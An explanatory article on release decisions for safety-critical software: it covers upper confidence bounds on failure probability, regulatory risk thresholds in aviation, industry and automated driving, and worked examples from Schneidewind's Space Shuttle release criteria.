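# Deciding when safety-critical software is safe enough to release: upper bounds on estimated failure risk

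## What does it mean to release software on an estimate of its failure risk?

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure or kill people, such as the software in aircraft, nuclear reactors, cars and medical devices. Each time a developer finishes a new version, someone has to decide whether to release it, test it further or redesign it. The evidence at that point is mainly the finished program and a record of its tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2000) point out in *Software Reliability and Dependability* that the hard evidence of extremely reliable software comes from systems with very long operational records, whereas a safety-critical system needs assurance before it enters service.

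One way to decide whether to release software is to compare an upper bound on its failure risk with a fixed threshold. Before seeing the evidence, the developer or a regulator sets the threshold, which is the highest failure probability or failure rate at which they will allow release. They then estimate the program's risk from tests and compute an upper confidence bound, a value that the true risk exceeds in only a small, stated share of such tests. They release the software only if the bound is at or below the threshold. Otherwise, the developer can change the design or run more tests, which will lower the bound if the program is good enough.

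Anyone who applies the rule has to decide four things: which harm to count, what threshold to set, how to estimate the risk, and how much confidence to require. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) gives an example that involves all four. An airliner has a system that warns the pilots when they are flying too close to the ground, and automated testing finds a combination of altitude, descent rate and distance to terrain for which the warning sounds too late. The harm to count is a late warning rather than, for example, a misspelt message on the display. The threshold depends on a judgement about how much risk society will accept. The estimate depends on how often aircraft across the fleet fly into that combination of conditions. Confidence matters because an estimated failure rate of 0.003 does not by itself show whether the true rate is above 0.001.

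Ray and Thakkar argue that repairing the fault may not be a simple solution, because changing a separately qualified component may reopen its certification, and the repaired version may still have a residual failure rate that somebody has to bound.

### Fixed faults, random inputs

A failure is an occasion when the software does not do what its users require. A fault is a defect in the software, such as a wrong comparison in one line of code, that can cause failures. A program can contain a fault for decades and never fail because of it.

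A program can have a probability of failure because it runs inside a larger system that supplies its inputs in an order nobody can predict. Its failures therefore occur at random, even though its faults are fixed. Software does not wear out as a valve does, and a deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input and internal state. Butler and Finelli acknowledge in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a program considered alone is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification.

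Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, traces the confusion to engineers' habit of calling software failures "systematic". The word correctly describes how a fault produces a failure, since a program that failed once on an input will fail on that input again until someone removes the fault. But it doesn't describe when failures occur, because nobody knows when the next triggering input will come. Nobody knows which inputs those are either, since a developer who knew would fix the program.

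It follows that the chance of failure depends on use as well as on code. Engineers describe use by an operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs that the software receives in service. For a system that acts only when called on, such as an emergency shutdown system, the resulting measure is the probability of failure on demand, or pfd. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes it as a sum over all possible demands x:

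pfd = Σ P(x) · F(x)

Here P(x) is the probability of demand x under the operational profile, and F(x) is 1 if the program fails dangerously on x and 0 if it does not. The program's faults determine F, and its environment determines P. Ray and Thakkar illustrate this with a small safety monitor in which a fault can cause a failure only for input values of 50 or more. In their assumed profile, such values make up about 0.57% of inputs, so the pfd cannot exceed that figure, however badly the faulty branch behaves. If the same monitor were moved to a site where most readings are above 50, that limit would no longer hold.

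Counting faults is a poor substitute for this sum. Littlewood reproduces data that Adams collected on nine large IBM products in the 1980s, in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Zhao calculates that removing 100 such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

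### From one input to many hours

Suppose that each input has the same probability p of causing a failure, and that the inputs are independent of one another. The program handles one input correctly with probability 1 − p, and n inputs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure in n inputs is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Statisticians call this the Bernoulli model, the same one that describes repeated tosses of a biased coin. Many programs, however, run continuously and read their sensors many times a second, so that hours are a more natural unit than inputs. If the program receives K inputs an hour, it receives n = Kt of them in t hours. When p is small, (1 − p) is very nearly e⁻ᵖ, and the chance of at least one failure in t hours becomes, as Butler and Finelli derive it,

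1 − e^(−Kpt)

The product Kp is the failure rate, the expected number of failures per hour. A program that receives ten inputs a second receives 360,000 in a ten-hour flight. Even if it fails on only one input in a million, the formula gives a 30% chance of at least one failure during the flight.

The continuous version is the Poisson model. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, use it to decide when to stop testing. They measure time in hours of processor execution, since a program that is not running cannot fail. If neither the program nor its environment changes, the expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the execution time.

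Both models depend on conditions that a tester has to justify. Zhao lists them for the demand-based case: the test demands are independent draws from the true operational profile, the software and its configuration stay the same, the system starts each demand from the same reset state, and the oracle (the means of telling whether an output was correct) makes no mistakes.

### Failures per demand and failures per hour

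A probability of failure on demand (pfd) can't be compared directly with a failure rate, because converting one to the other depends on how often demands occur. Littlewood gives a typical figure for each. The software-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England had to meet a pfd of 10⁻³, or one failure in a thousand demands. Requirements for aircraft flight control can be as strict as 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour. If a plant called on its protection system once a year, a pfd of 10⁻³ would mean one failure to act in a thousand years, or about 10⁻⁷ per hour. The flight control requirement would then be about a hundred times stricter, rather than the million times suggested by the original figures, and the ratio would change again if emergencies were more frequent.

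### Reliable and safe are not the same

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) follows the American National Standards Institute in defining reliability as the probability of failure-free operation for a specified period in a specified environment. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, so a program that often prints a date in the wrong format is unreliable but may still be safe.

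Conversely, and more worryingly, an accident can happen even when every component of a system works exactly as specified, as Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in a 2020 column for Communications of the ACM. Her example is a gun, which harms nobody when fired in an empty desert but is lethal in a crowded shopping centre, though it works just as reliably in both places. The inertial reference software of the Ariane 4 rocket was safe in that launcher but led to the loss of an Ariane 5 when engineers reused it there. In Leveson's experience, software accidents almost always stem from unsafe requirements, and a harmful output that meets a flawed requirement will count as a success in testing.

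Leveson rejects probabilistic estimates of safety altogether. She writes that she has examined hundreds of accident reports, and that virtually every one concerned a system whose risk assessment had shown that the accident could or would not happen. These reports cannot show how often such assessments are wrong, because systems that never had an accident produce no accident reports. But they are good evidence that a low estimate can leave out the harm that later occurs. The release rule should therefore define the failures it counts by their effect on people. Littlewood and Strigini take the same view of reliability in general, arguing that a failure should mean a bad effect on the system's user, whether or not the program complied with its written specification. A dangerous failure here means one that can lead to harm, and the threshold applies only to dangerous failures.

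### An estimate of zero and a bound of 3%

Suppose a tester draws 100 demands at random from the operational profile and the program handles all of them correctly. The natural estimate of the pfd is the number of failures divided by the number of tests, which is 0/100, or zero. This is a point estimate, a single best-fitting value. It would also be zero after ten or ten thousand failure-free tests, so it doesn't reflect how much testing was done. The standard formula for a margin of error doesn't help, because it breaks down when the event has never occurred, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback observe in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*.

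To obtain an upper bound, the tester works out how surprising 100 successes would be for various true values of the pfd.

| True pfd | Chance of 100 tests without a failure |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 3% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 0.003% |

A run of 100 demands without a failure is hardly compatible with a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10%, but entirely compatible with a pfd of 1%. The 95% upper bound is the pfd at which the chance of a failure-free run drops to 5%. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 0.0295, or about 3%. For more than 30 demands, the bound is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of demands. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this shortcut in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting series of operations without a complication.

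If the threshold is one failure in a thousand demands, a developer who looked only at the point estimate of zero would release this program. Under the release rule the developer may not, because the upper bound is about thirty times the threshold. There is too little evidence so far that the program is safe enough, and the amount needed grows quickly as the threshold falls.

The 95% describes the testing method, which gives a bound below the true pfd in no more than 5% of such tests. It is not the probability that this particular program has a pfd below 3%. To find that probability, an assessor needs Bayesian inference, which updates a prior belief about the pfd with the test results. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes how an assessor's confidence in such a bound can be part of the justification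 for certifying or rejecting a program.

A bound is just as useful when tests do produce failures. Musa and Ackerman follow a system that failed 98 times in about 11 hours of execution while programmers corrected faults. They fit a reliability growth model, which predicts future failures from those found and fixed so far. The most likely current failure rate was 0.85 per hour and the 95% upper bound was 1.47, against an objective of 0.05, so the system was clearly not ready. The best estimate was that another 5 hours of execution would bring the rate down to the objective, but the managers had to plan for 10 to be 95% sure.

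### The two wrong decisions

Because the evidence is a sample, the decision maker may release a system that does not meet the threshold or hold back one that does. Engineers call the chance of the first error the consumer's risk and the chance of the second the producer's risk. The names come from acceptance sampling, in which a buyer inspects part of a delivered lot and then accepts or rejects all of it. *Acceptance Sampling (glossary)*, an entry in SEBoK, an online guide to systems engineering, describes the possible outcomes.

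The names also reflect who bears the loss. When an unsafe system goes into service, the harm falls on passengers, patients or people who live near the plant, most of whom had no say in the decision. When a safe system is held back, the developer bears the cost of more tests and lost sales. Littlewood and Strigini mention licensing delays "with huge costs" where a regulator lacks confidence in a new product. The delay can also harm the public, because if the new system is safer than the one it would replace, people remain exposed to the less safe one in the meantime.

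The table above shows both risks for a developer who sets the threshold at 3% and releases only after 100 tests without a failure. The consumer's risk is highest for a program with a pfd just above 3%, which has an almost 5% chance of passing every test. The producer's risk is much larger. A program with a pfd of 1%, three times better than required, fails at least one test 63% of the time, and even a program thirty times better than required does so about 10% of the time.

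The share of released programs that are unsafe depends on what developers submit, so it can differ from the consumer's risk. With a consumer's risk of 5%, if developers submitted a hundred programs, all with a pfd just above 3%, about five would pass, and every released program would be unsafe.

Testing further is often better than accepting either error, and Musa and Ackerman give a procedure for doing so, meant for buyers who want to check a supplier's claim. The buyer plots each failure on a chart against the execution time at which it happened. The chart has one region for accepting the software and another for continuing the test. In their example, the objective is 0.1 failures per hour, and the buyer tolerates a 10% chance of error in either direction and a departure from the objective by a factor of two. The first two failures come after 8 and 16 hours, and each time the buyer keeps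 testing. The third comes at 62 hours, when the observed rate is about half the objective, and the buyer accepts the software.

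## How is the acceptable level of risk chosen?

Regulators usually judge on society's behalf how much risk is acceptable, and Littlewood expects them to weigh a system's benefits against the consequences of its failures. Engineers then turn that judgement into a number for the software. They start from the accident rate that the regulator tolerates, assign part of it to the system and part of the system's share to the software, and divide the software's share by how often the system runs or has to act.

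Suppose a regulator tolerates one accident in 100,000 years from a certain kind of emergency at a chemical plant, and the emergency arises about once in ten years. In 100,000 years the plant would go through about 10,000 emergencies, and its protection may fail in only one of them. The protection as a whole therefore needs a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁴. If a simple mechanical backup fails one time in ten, the computer-based system needs a pfd of only 10⁻³. That system includes sensors and valves as well as software. If the engineers allocate half of its allowed failures to the hardware, the threshold for the software is a pfd of 5 × 10⁻⁴, or one dangerous failure in 2,000 demands.

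The credit for the backup is the weakest step, because it assumes that the two systems fail independently. If a flood disabled both, or both designs shared a mistaken requirement, the real risk could be up to ten times higher than the engineers calculated. The engineers also need to know how likely each kind of computer failure is to cause an accident. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) places this analysis of the wider system before the design of the computer, so that the designers know their target from the start.

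The choice between a threshold per hour and one per flight also matters. Littlewood and Strigini note that flight control systems are most likely to fail dangerously at take-off and landing, so a threshold per flight may suit them better. A threshold per hour allows a longer flight more total risk, even though the extra hours are spent cruising, when dangerous failures are less likely.

### One in a billion flight hours

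Aviation's threshold of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour came from the same kind of reasoning. The Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, gives its history in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which describes an accepted way for manufacturers to show that an aircraft's systems are safe. The figure goes back to the British Civil Aviation Authority's work on Concorde in the 1960s:

1. The authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.
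2. It estimated that hazards in the aircraft's own systems caused about 10% of them, and so allowed 10⁻⁷ per hour for systems.
3. It assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, such as the loss of all flight controls, and gave each an equal share of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The authority assumed 100 catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft because analysing every hazard and adding up the risks had proved impractical. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have three times the tolerated risk, though many conditions are probably well below the limit.

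Littlewood and Strigini calculate that at 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one over 30 years. That implies about 100 million flight hours for the fleet, or some 3,500 a year for each aircraft. They consider the requirement reasonable because the system is probably one of many critical systems on the aircraft. If all hundred failure conditions were at the limit, the same fleet could expect about ten catastrophes in 30 years.

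The FAA sets looser limits on the probability of less severe failures. It defines this probability as an average per flight hour over the life of all aircraft of a type.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Distress and possibly injuries among passengers | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | 10⁻⁷ |
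| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

These limits are approximate. Because data on component failures are imprecise, the FAA may accept a calculated probability up to three times the limit for hazardous and catastrophic conditions.

The current text also limits the use of 10⁻⁹ to evaluating "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard, and the FAA does not treat the figure as a goal for the accident rate. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is, except in a few cases that the FAA regards as practically impossible. Even a calculated probability below 10⁻⁹ is insufficient if experience shows that the failure condition can occur.

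The most important restriction for software is in the definitions. The FAA classes mistakes in requirements, design and implementation, including software faults, as errors, which may cause failures but do not count as failures themselves. Littlewood and Strigini accordingly quote the aviation requirement as "excluding software faults". An aircraft can therefore formally meet the 10⁻⁹ limit even if nobody has estimated how often its software fails.

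The FAA has kept the Concorde figures because aircraft remain acceptably safe in service. This safety record is good evidence that fail-safe design, engineering judgement and numerical limits work together, but it does not show how much the numerical limits contributed or whether the combination would work as well for a new kind of system.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines classes of threshold. Engineers assign each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) based on how much it must reduce risk. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) lists the upper limit for each level, and each level ranges from that limit down to a tenth of it.

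| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Probability of failure per hour, for continuous operation |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The columns differ by a factor of 10,000, which is close to the number of hours in a year, so they describe nearly the same accident rate for a system that has to act about once a year. The pfd required of the Sizewell B protection system, 10⁻³, is on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3.

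Safety integrity levels (SILs) apply to a complete safety function, including its hardware. Ladkin notes that IEC 61508 has no explicit numerical requirement for software, because its figures concern random failures and it classifies software failures as systematic. Ladkin does not necessarily support that distinction, and Littlewood rejects it as a reason to avoid probabilities. In practice, engineers can describe a program as suitable for SIL 3 based on how they developed it, without estimating its failure rate.

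### An absolute rate, a comparison or the lowest practicable risk

The aviation and IEC 61508 limits are absolute, meaning that the system must fail less often than a stated rate. An absolute threshold doesn't have to be a rate, and for the Space Shuttle's software it was one predicted remaining failure. The great advantage of absolute thresholds is that designers know them before they begin and can divide them among the parts of a system.

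The objection is that an absolute figure doesn't account for the risk of the alternative. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where the human activity being replaced is itself quite prone to failure. A moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients, but applying aviation's threshold would prevent its use. An absolute figure can also be too lenient, since a developer who has met it has no further reason to make even a cheap improvement.

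A comparative threshold requires the new system to be at least as safe as the present way of doing the task. The European Union takes this approach in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, its approval rules for automated driving systems. The manufacturer must show that its vehicle poses no unreasonable safety risks compared with similar transport services, and it sets its own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of technology. A footnote gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. The manufacturer may use a different measure if it can demonstrate the same absence of unreasonable risk.

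The EU figure equals Concorde's allowance for all system-related catastrophes, but the British authority counted accidents, any of which could kill everyone on board, while the EU counts individual deaths.

According to the interpretation of the regulation by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), the figure comes from aggregated data on current road accidents in the EU. It therefore does not take account of how well competent and careful drivers perform, although the regulation requires manufacturers to consider this where data exist. The aggregated data include crashes caused by drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a system could match the figure and still be worse than a good driver.

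The latest revision, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), left the annex with the fatality figure unchanged. It made it possible to approve automated valet parking systems, which let a car park itself in a designated area, in unlimited numbers. The scheme for driverless vehicles had allowed only 1,500 registrations of each type a year. The regulation also added technical requirements for parking, including a maximum speed of 30 km/h.

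The United Nations has also chosen a comparison, but its central principle includes no such figure. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the January 2026 draft required a system to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. The UN's vehicle forum adopted the global rules in June, and UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must demonstrate that their systems pose "no unreasonable risk". According to the meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative had told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, the manufacturer's safety argument and monitoring in service than on strict pass or fail criteria. This gives manufacturers flexibility but leaves them to work out a careful driver's failure rate.

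The argument for a comparison, that nobody should be worse off than before, is easy to explain to the public. In its comments on the draft EU regulation, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected that this is too little and asked for criteria stricter than recent accident data, because automated driving should help the EU meet its road safety targets rather than "merely continue the status quo". It also wanted the minimum safety level to cover serious injuries as well as deaths. JRC partly agrees, suggesting that manufacturers may consider society's low tolerance of crashes by automated vehicles, and that raising the criteria over time may be good practice.

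A comparison also needs a reliable baseline. JRC notes that accident data is hard to break down by the roads and conditions in which a particular system will drive, that databases record severity differently, and that there is little data on the most severe crashes. A developer with several defensible baselines could choose the most lenient one.

British safety law requires risks to be kept "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until the money, time or trouble needed to reduce it further would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. A developer who has met a fixed risk figure must therefore still make improvements that take little money, time or trouble.

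However, ALARP alone sets no threshold to compare an upper bound against. It also depends on a judgement about costs that usually starts with the developer, who would have to pay them. British regulators therefore combine ALARP with a limit above which they will not normally accept a risk, whatever it would cost to reduce. Release then requires an upper bound below that limit, and the developer must also show that no reasonable improvement remains.

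### Standards that put no number on software

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, defines five levels based on how serious the effects of a failure could be, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). It does not set a failure rate that a program must meet. Higher levels require the developer to satisfy more objectives in planning, reviewing and testing, with more frequent independent checks. At level A, for example, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

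Engineers traditionally found design errors by testing a system exhaustively or inspecting it directly. According to the FAA, these methods may still work for simple systems, but exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible because nobody can determine all its states, or impractical because it would take too many tests. The FAA therefore accepts development assurance, which is planned and systematic work to find and correct errors. The rigour of this work depends on how severe the effects of a failure could be.

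IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, has required manufacturers to assume a 100% probability that the software will fail, because experts have not agreed on a statistical method for estimating how often software fails. Manufacturers then have to classify the software by the harm a failure could cause. They can lower the risk with safeguards outside the software, such as a mechanical stop that limits the dose a pump can deliver.

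The two conventions distort a risk calculation in opposite directions. Aviation engineers usually leave software faults out of the calculation, which amounts to assuming that the software never fails. Medical device manufacturers who follow the IEC 62304 assumption calculate the same risk for software that almost never fails as for software that fails often. Their assumption is the safer of the two if it leads them to add an independent safeguard, but they cannot use it to judge whether improving the program would have been a better use of resources.

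Littlewood and Strigini accept that complex software may have requirements that no one can yet verify. But they think it is unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements when engineers treat the rest of the system's risk numerically. They consider even an unverifiable requirement useful because it records what the wider system needs.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, makes a related argument from ALARP. Engineers cannot show that they have reduced a risk as far as practicable if their calculation directs them to the wrong part of the system. In Ashmore's example, an accident happens if component C fails, or if both a program and its mechanical backup fail. The backup has a failure probability of 10⁻², and C has one of 10⁻⁵. The result depends on what the engineers assume about the program:

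| Assumed failure probability of the program | Program and backup both fail | C fails | Main source of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³¹ | 10⁻³³ | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | Program and backup |
| 1 | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ | Program and backup |

According to Ashmore, engineers without an estimate of the program's failure probability commonly use an implausibly low figure such as 10⁻³¹. If the true figure is 10⁻², this would lead them to work on C, but halving C's failure probability would reduce the total risk by less than 5%, while halving the backup's would reduce it by about 45%. Assuming that the program always fails can also mislead them, because it would lead them to work on the backup even if the true figure were 10⁻⁴. The program and backup would then fail together with a probability of only 10⁻⁶, and working on C would reduce the risk more.

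Ashmore needs only a rough figure for this purpose, since an estimate within a factor of ten is enough to show where the main risk lies. More accurate estimates are sometimes possible for small programs. Ashmore describes an automated test set-up on ordinary hardware that could, within a day, check every possible input of a program with three 8-bit numbers and three on-off flags.

But the methods do not suit every program, so Ashmore thinks standards are unlikely to require them. A developer who does only what the standard requires may then miss a chance to reduce risk, even where an estimate was available. This is a strong argument for estimating software failure rates where possible, but it concerns where to direct effort within a design. A rough estimate can guide that effort without being good enough to justify a release.

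### The same rate in a larger fleet

A per-hour threshold limits the risk of each hour of use, so expected harm grows with total hours of use. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports International Energy Agency figures for robotaxis, or driverless taxis. Private fleets in China and the United States reached 8,000 vehicles in 2025, and the agency forecasts between 700,000 and three million worldwide by 2035. The table applies the EU's indicative rate of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour to these fleets and to a fleet of 1,500 vehicles, assuming each vehicle drives ten hours a day.

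| Vehicles | Hours of operation a year | Expected deaths a year at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 5.5 million | 0.5 |
| 8,000 | 29 million | 3 |
| 700,000 | 2.6 billion | 260 |
| 3,000,000 | 11 billion | 1,100 |

A regulator who accepted one death every two years might not accept three a day from a larger fleet of equally safe vehicles. Whether three a day is acceptable depends partly on what the robotaxis replace. If human drivers would have caused 2,000 deaths in the same hours, the fleet saves lives, but if people would not otherwise have made most of the trips, many of the deaths are additional.

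Aviation's definitions contain a similar tension. The FAA accepts a catastrophic failure condition only if nobody expects it to occur during the operating life of an aircraft type. That requirement applies to the whole fleet, but the numerical guide of 10⁻⁹ per hour does not change with fleet size. With 10,000 aircraft instead of 1,000, the 10% chance of a failure that Littlewood and Strigini calculated becomes nearly two in three.

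A regulator can set the tolerable number of accidents for the whole fleet and divide it by the fleet's expected hours, which gives a stricter rate for a larger fleet. It can also limit the fleet's size, as the EU did with its cap of 1,500 registrations. A passenger on a single trip has reason to care mainly about the rate, since the number of other vehicles on the road barely changes the risk of that trip.

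### Why the threshold comes before the results

A developer who is allowed to choose the threshold after seeing the test results can always choose one that the software meets. Even a small change to the threshold matters. Suppose the threshold is a pfd of 10⁻³ and the developer plans to release the software only after 3,000 demands without a failure. A program with a pfd of exactly 10⁻³ has a 5% chance of passing.

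Suppose the program fails once. The 95% upper bound is then about 1.6 × 10⁻³, and the developer argues that this is still safe enough and raises the threshold to match. The developer might be right about this program, but anyone who would raise the threshold after one failure is really following a different rule, which is to release software that fails at most once. A program at the original threshold passes that test 20% of the time, or 42% if the developer would also raise the threshold after two failures. The test therefore no longer rejects such a program 95% of the time, as the stated confidence implies.

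The developer could get the same result by reclassifying the one failure as not dangerous instead of changing the threshold. The definition of a dangerous failure therefore also needs to be set in advance, along with the amount of testing and the level of confidence. A regulator can still revise the threshold between releases, for example by tightening it as JRC suggests, and apply the new figure to untested versions.

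## How did the Space Shuttle programme turn predictions into a release rule?

NASA flew the Space Shuttle from 1981 to 2011 and relied on its main flight program for every control action, including those the crew made by hand. *Statistical Software Engineering* (National Research Council, 1996) describes a program of about 420,000 lines that ran on four synchronised computers. The computers compared inputs and outputs every three or four milliseconds, and the system dropped any computer that failed.

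Running four computers protected the Shuttle against a broken computer but not against a fault in the program, because all four ran identical copies. In September 1981, while the crew of the second flight practised an emergency landing in Spain in a simulator, all four froze at once. The crew recovered by switching to a fifth computer with separately written backup software. *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) traces the freeze to code that went wrong only if the third engine failed within about 0.9 to 1.4 seconds of the second. The first mission had already flown with this fault.

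### Two conditions for release

NASA issued a new release, or operational increment, about once a year. Schneidewind (1997), in *Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software*, proposed a rule for deciding when a release was ready and applied it to four of them, labelled OI-A to OI-D. The software is ready when both of these conditions hold:

r(t) < r_c

T_F(t) > t_m

Here t is the total test time, r(t) is the predicted number of remaining failures, and r_c is the critical value it must stay below. T_F(t) is the predicted time to the next failure, and t_m is the mission length. Schneidewind suggested setting r_c to one, as the Shuttle's software managers did, because one or more remaining failures is an unacceptable risk in safety-critical software.

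A risk criterion metric measures how far the software is from each limit:

(r − r_c) / r_c for remaining failures

(t_m − T_F) / t_m for time to next failure

A positive value means unsafe, a negative value means safe, and zero means the prediction is exactly at the limit. Managers can plot each metric against test time and see when it crosses zero. For OI-D, the metric for remaining failures crossed zero at 57 intervals of 30 days.

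If either condition fails, the developer keeps testing and correcting faults until the model predicts that both will hold. Schneidewind says a developer who cannot afford the extra testing should assess the risk of releasing early, so the rule does not absolutely forbid releasing software that misses the threshold.

Schneidewind chose to count remaining failures because it was not clear how a failure rate could be a meaningful criterion for safety. The developer has to find and remove the remaining faults, and the predicted number indicates whether any are likely to exist. However, counting faults gives rare failures the same weight as frequent ones. The condition on time to next failure is meant to cover the risk to a particular mission.

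### How the model predicts remaining failures

Both predictions come from a reliability growth model that Schneidewind developed. It divides test time into intervals, each of 30 days of continuous execution for the Shuttle, and assumes that the failure rate falls by the same proportion in every interval as programmers correct the faults that testing exposes. The failure rate at the start of interval s is α, and β is the proportional rate at which it declines. By the end of interval t, the rate has fallen to α · exp(−β(t − s + 1)). Adding up all the failures expected from then on gives the number remaining:

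r(t) = (α/β) · exp(−β(t − s + 1))

The model uses failure data from interval s onward. Schneidewind argues that old failures are a poor guide to future ones because the program and its development process have since changed. The method therefore fits the curve from each possible starting interval and sets s to the one with the smallest mean squared error between predictions and observations.

The model also assumes that programmers remove every fault that causes a failure, and it does not count repeat failures caused by faults that have not yet been corrected.

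### The decision on release OI-A

OI-A had seven failures in its first 18 intervals, about a year and a half of execution. The best starting interval was 9, with α = 0.534 failures per interval and β = 0.061, so the failure rate fell by about 6% per interval.

The predicted number of failures from interval 9 onwards, if execution never stops, is α/β, or 8.75. Ten of those intervals have passed by the end of interval 18, so the predicted number of remaining failures is 8.75 × exp(−0.061 × 10) = 8.75 × 0.543, or 4.76.

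The predicted time to the next failure is the time in which the model expects one of those 4.76 failures to occur:

4.76 × (1 − exp(−0.061 · T_F)) = 1

This gives 3.87 intervals, or about 116 days of execution. A typical mission lasted eight days, or 0.267 intervals.

| | After 18 intervals | Forecast for 52 intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted remaining failures | 4.76 | 0.60 |
| Metric for remaining failures | 3.76 (unsafe) | −0.40 (safe) |
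| Predicted time to next failure | 3.87 intervals | No finite value |
| Metric for time to next failure | −13.49 (safe) | Safe for a mission of any length |
| Decision | Continue testing | Ready for release |

After 18 intervals, OI-A easily met the time condition but had nearly five times the permitted number of remaining failures. The forecast for 52 intervals assumes that another 34 intervals of testing, nearly three years of execution, would produce about four more failures and that programmers would correct the underlying faults. According to Schneidewind, testing beyond that point would bring no important gain in reliability. The number of remaining failures halves about every 11 intervals, so each halving removes fewer failures than the one before.

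At 52 intervals, the model predicts less than one more failure however long the software runs, so the equation for the time to next failure has no solution and Schneidewind gives no predicted time. The condition still holds, since the expected wait is longer than any mission.

The same is true whenever the predicted number of remaining failures is below one. With a critical value of one, software that meets the condition on remaining failures also meets the condition on time, provided both predictions come from the same fitted curve. The condition on time could change a decision only if managers allowed more than one remaining failure.

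### Checking the predictions

Nobody can observe how many failures remain in a program, so Schneidewind assumed that a release had none left if it had run for years without another failure report. Schneidewind then took the number of failures reported after 18 or 20 intervals as the "actual" number remaining at that point.

| Release | Intervals of data used | Predicted remaining failures | Failures reported later | Interval of last reported failure |
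|---|---|---|---|---|
| OI-A | 18 | 4.76 | Unknown | 17.17 |
| OI-B | 20 | 0.95 | 1 | 63.67 |
| OI-C | 20 | 1.87 | 2 | 43.80 |
| OI-D | 18 | 7.36 | 4 | 65.03 |

The predictions for OI-B and OI-C were close. The one for OI-D was too high, which is the safer mistake because it would have prolonged testing. Schneidewind compared 18 predictions with observed values, including remaining failures, total failures, required test times and times to next failure, and found a mean relative error of about 23%.

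This average combines very good and very poor predictions. Based on errors recalculated from the published figures, 11 of the 18 predictions were within 8% of the observed value, and the other seven were off by 24% to 84%. Some predictions also overlap. The same overestimate for OI-D counts as an 84% error in remaining failures but only a 24% error in total failures, because the total includes the ten failures that had already happened.

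The observed values are also uncertain, because the counts of later failures are minimums. OI-B ran for about 50 intervals, more than four years of execution, without a failure and then failed once more. Under Schneidewind's assumption, an analyst who checked OI-B at interval 60 would have concluded that no failures remained.

The predictions can also depend heavily on the starting interval. For OI-D, the method selected interval 6 to predict remaining failures and interval 5 to predict the time to the next failure. Three failures occurred in interval 5, so including it makes the early failure rate higher and the decline steeper. With parameters fitted to the data from interval 5 onward, the same formula predicts about 1.7 remaining failures instead of 7.36. The number reported later was four.

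An earlier version of the method gives a harder test. *Applying reliability models to the maintenance of Space Shuttle software* (Schneidewind, 1992) proposed ending testing when only 0.1% of a release's expected failures, or about 0.01 failures, remained. The paper applied this rule to three releases whose failure records match those of OI-B, OI-C and OI-D.

| Release | Predicted stopping point (intervals) | Interval of last reported failure |
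|---|---|---|
| OI-B | 52.9 | 64 |
| OI-C | 54.0 | 44 |
| OI-D | 63.0 | 66 |

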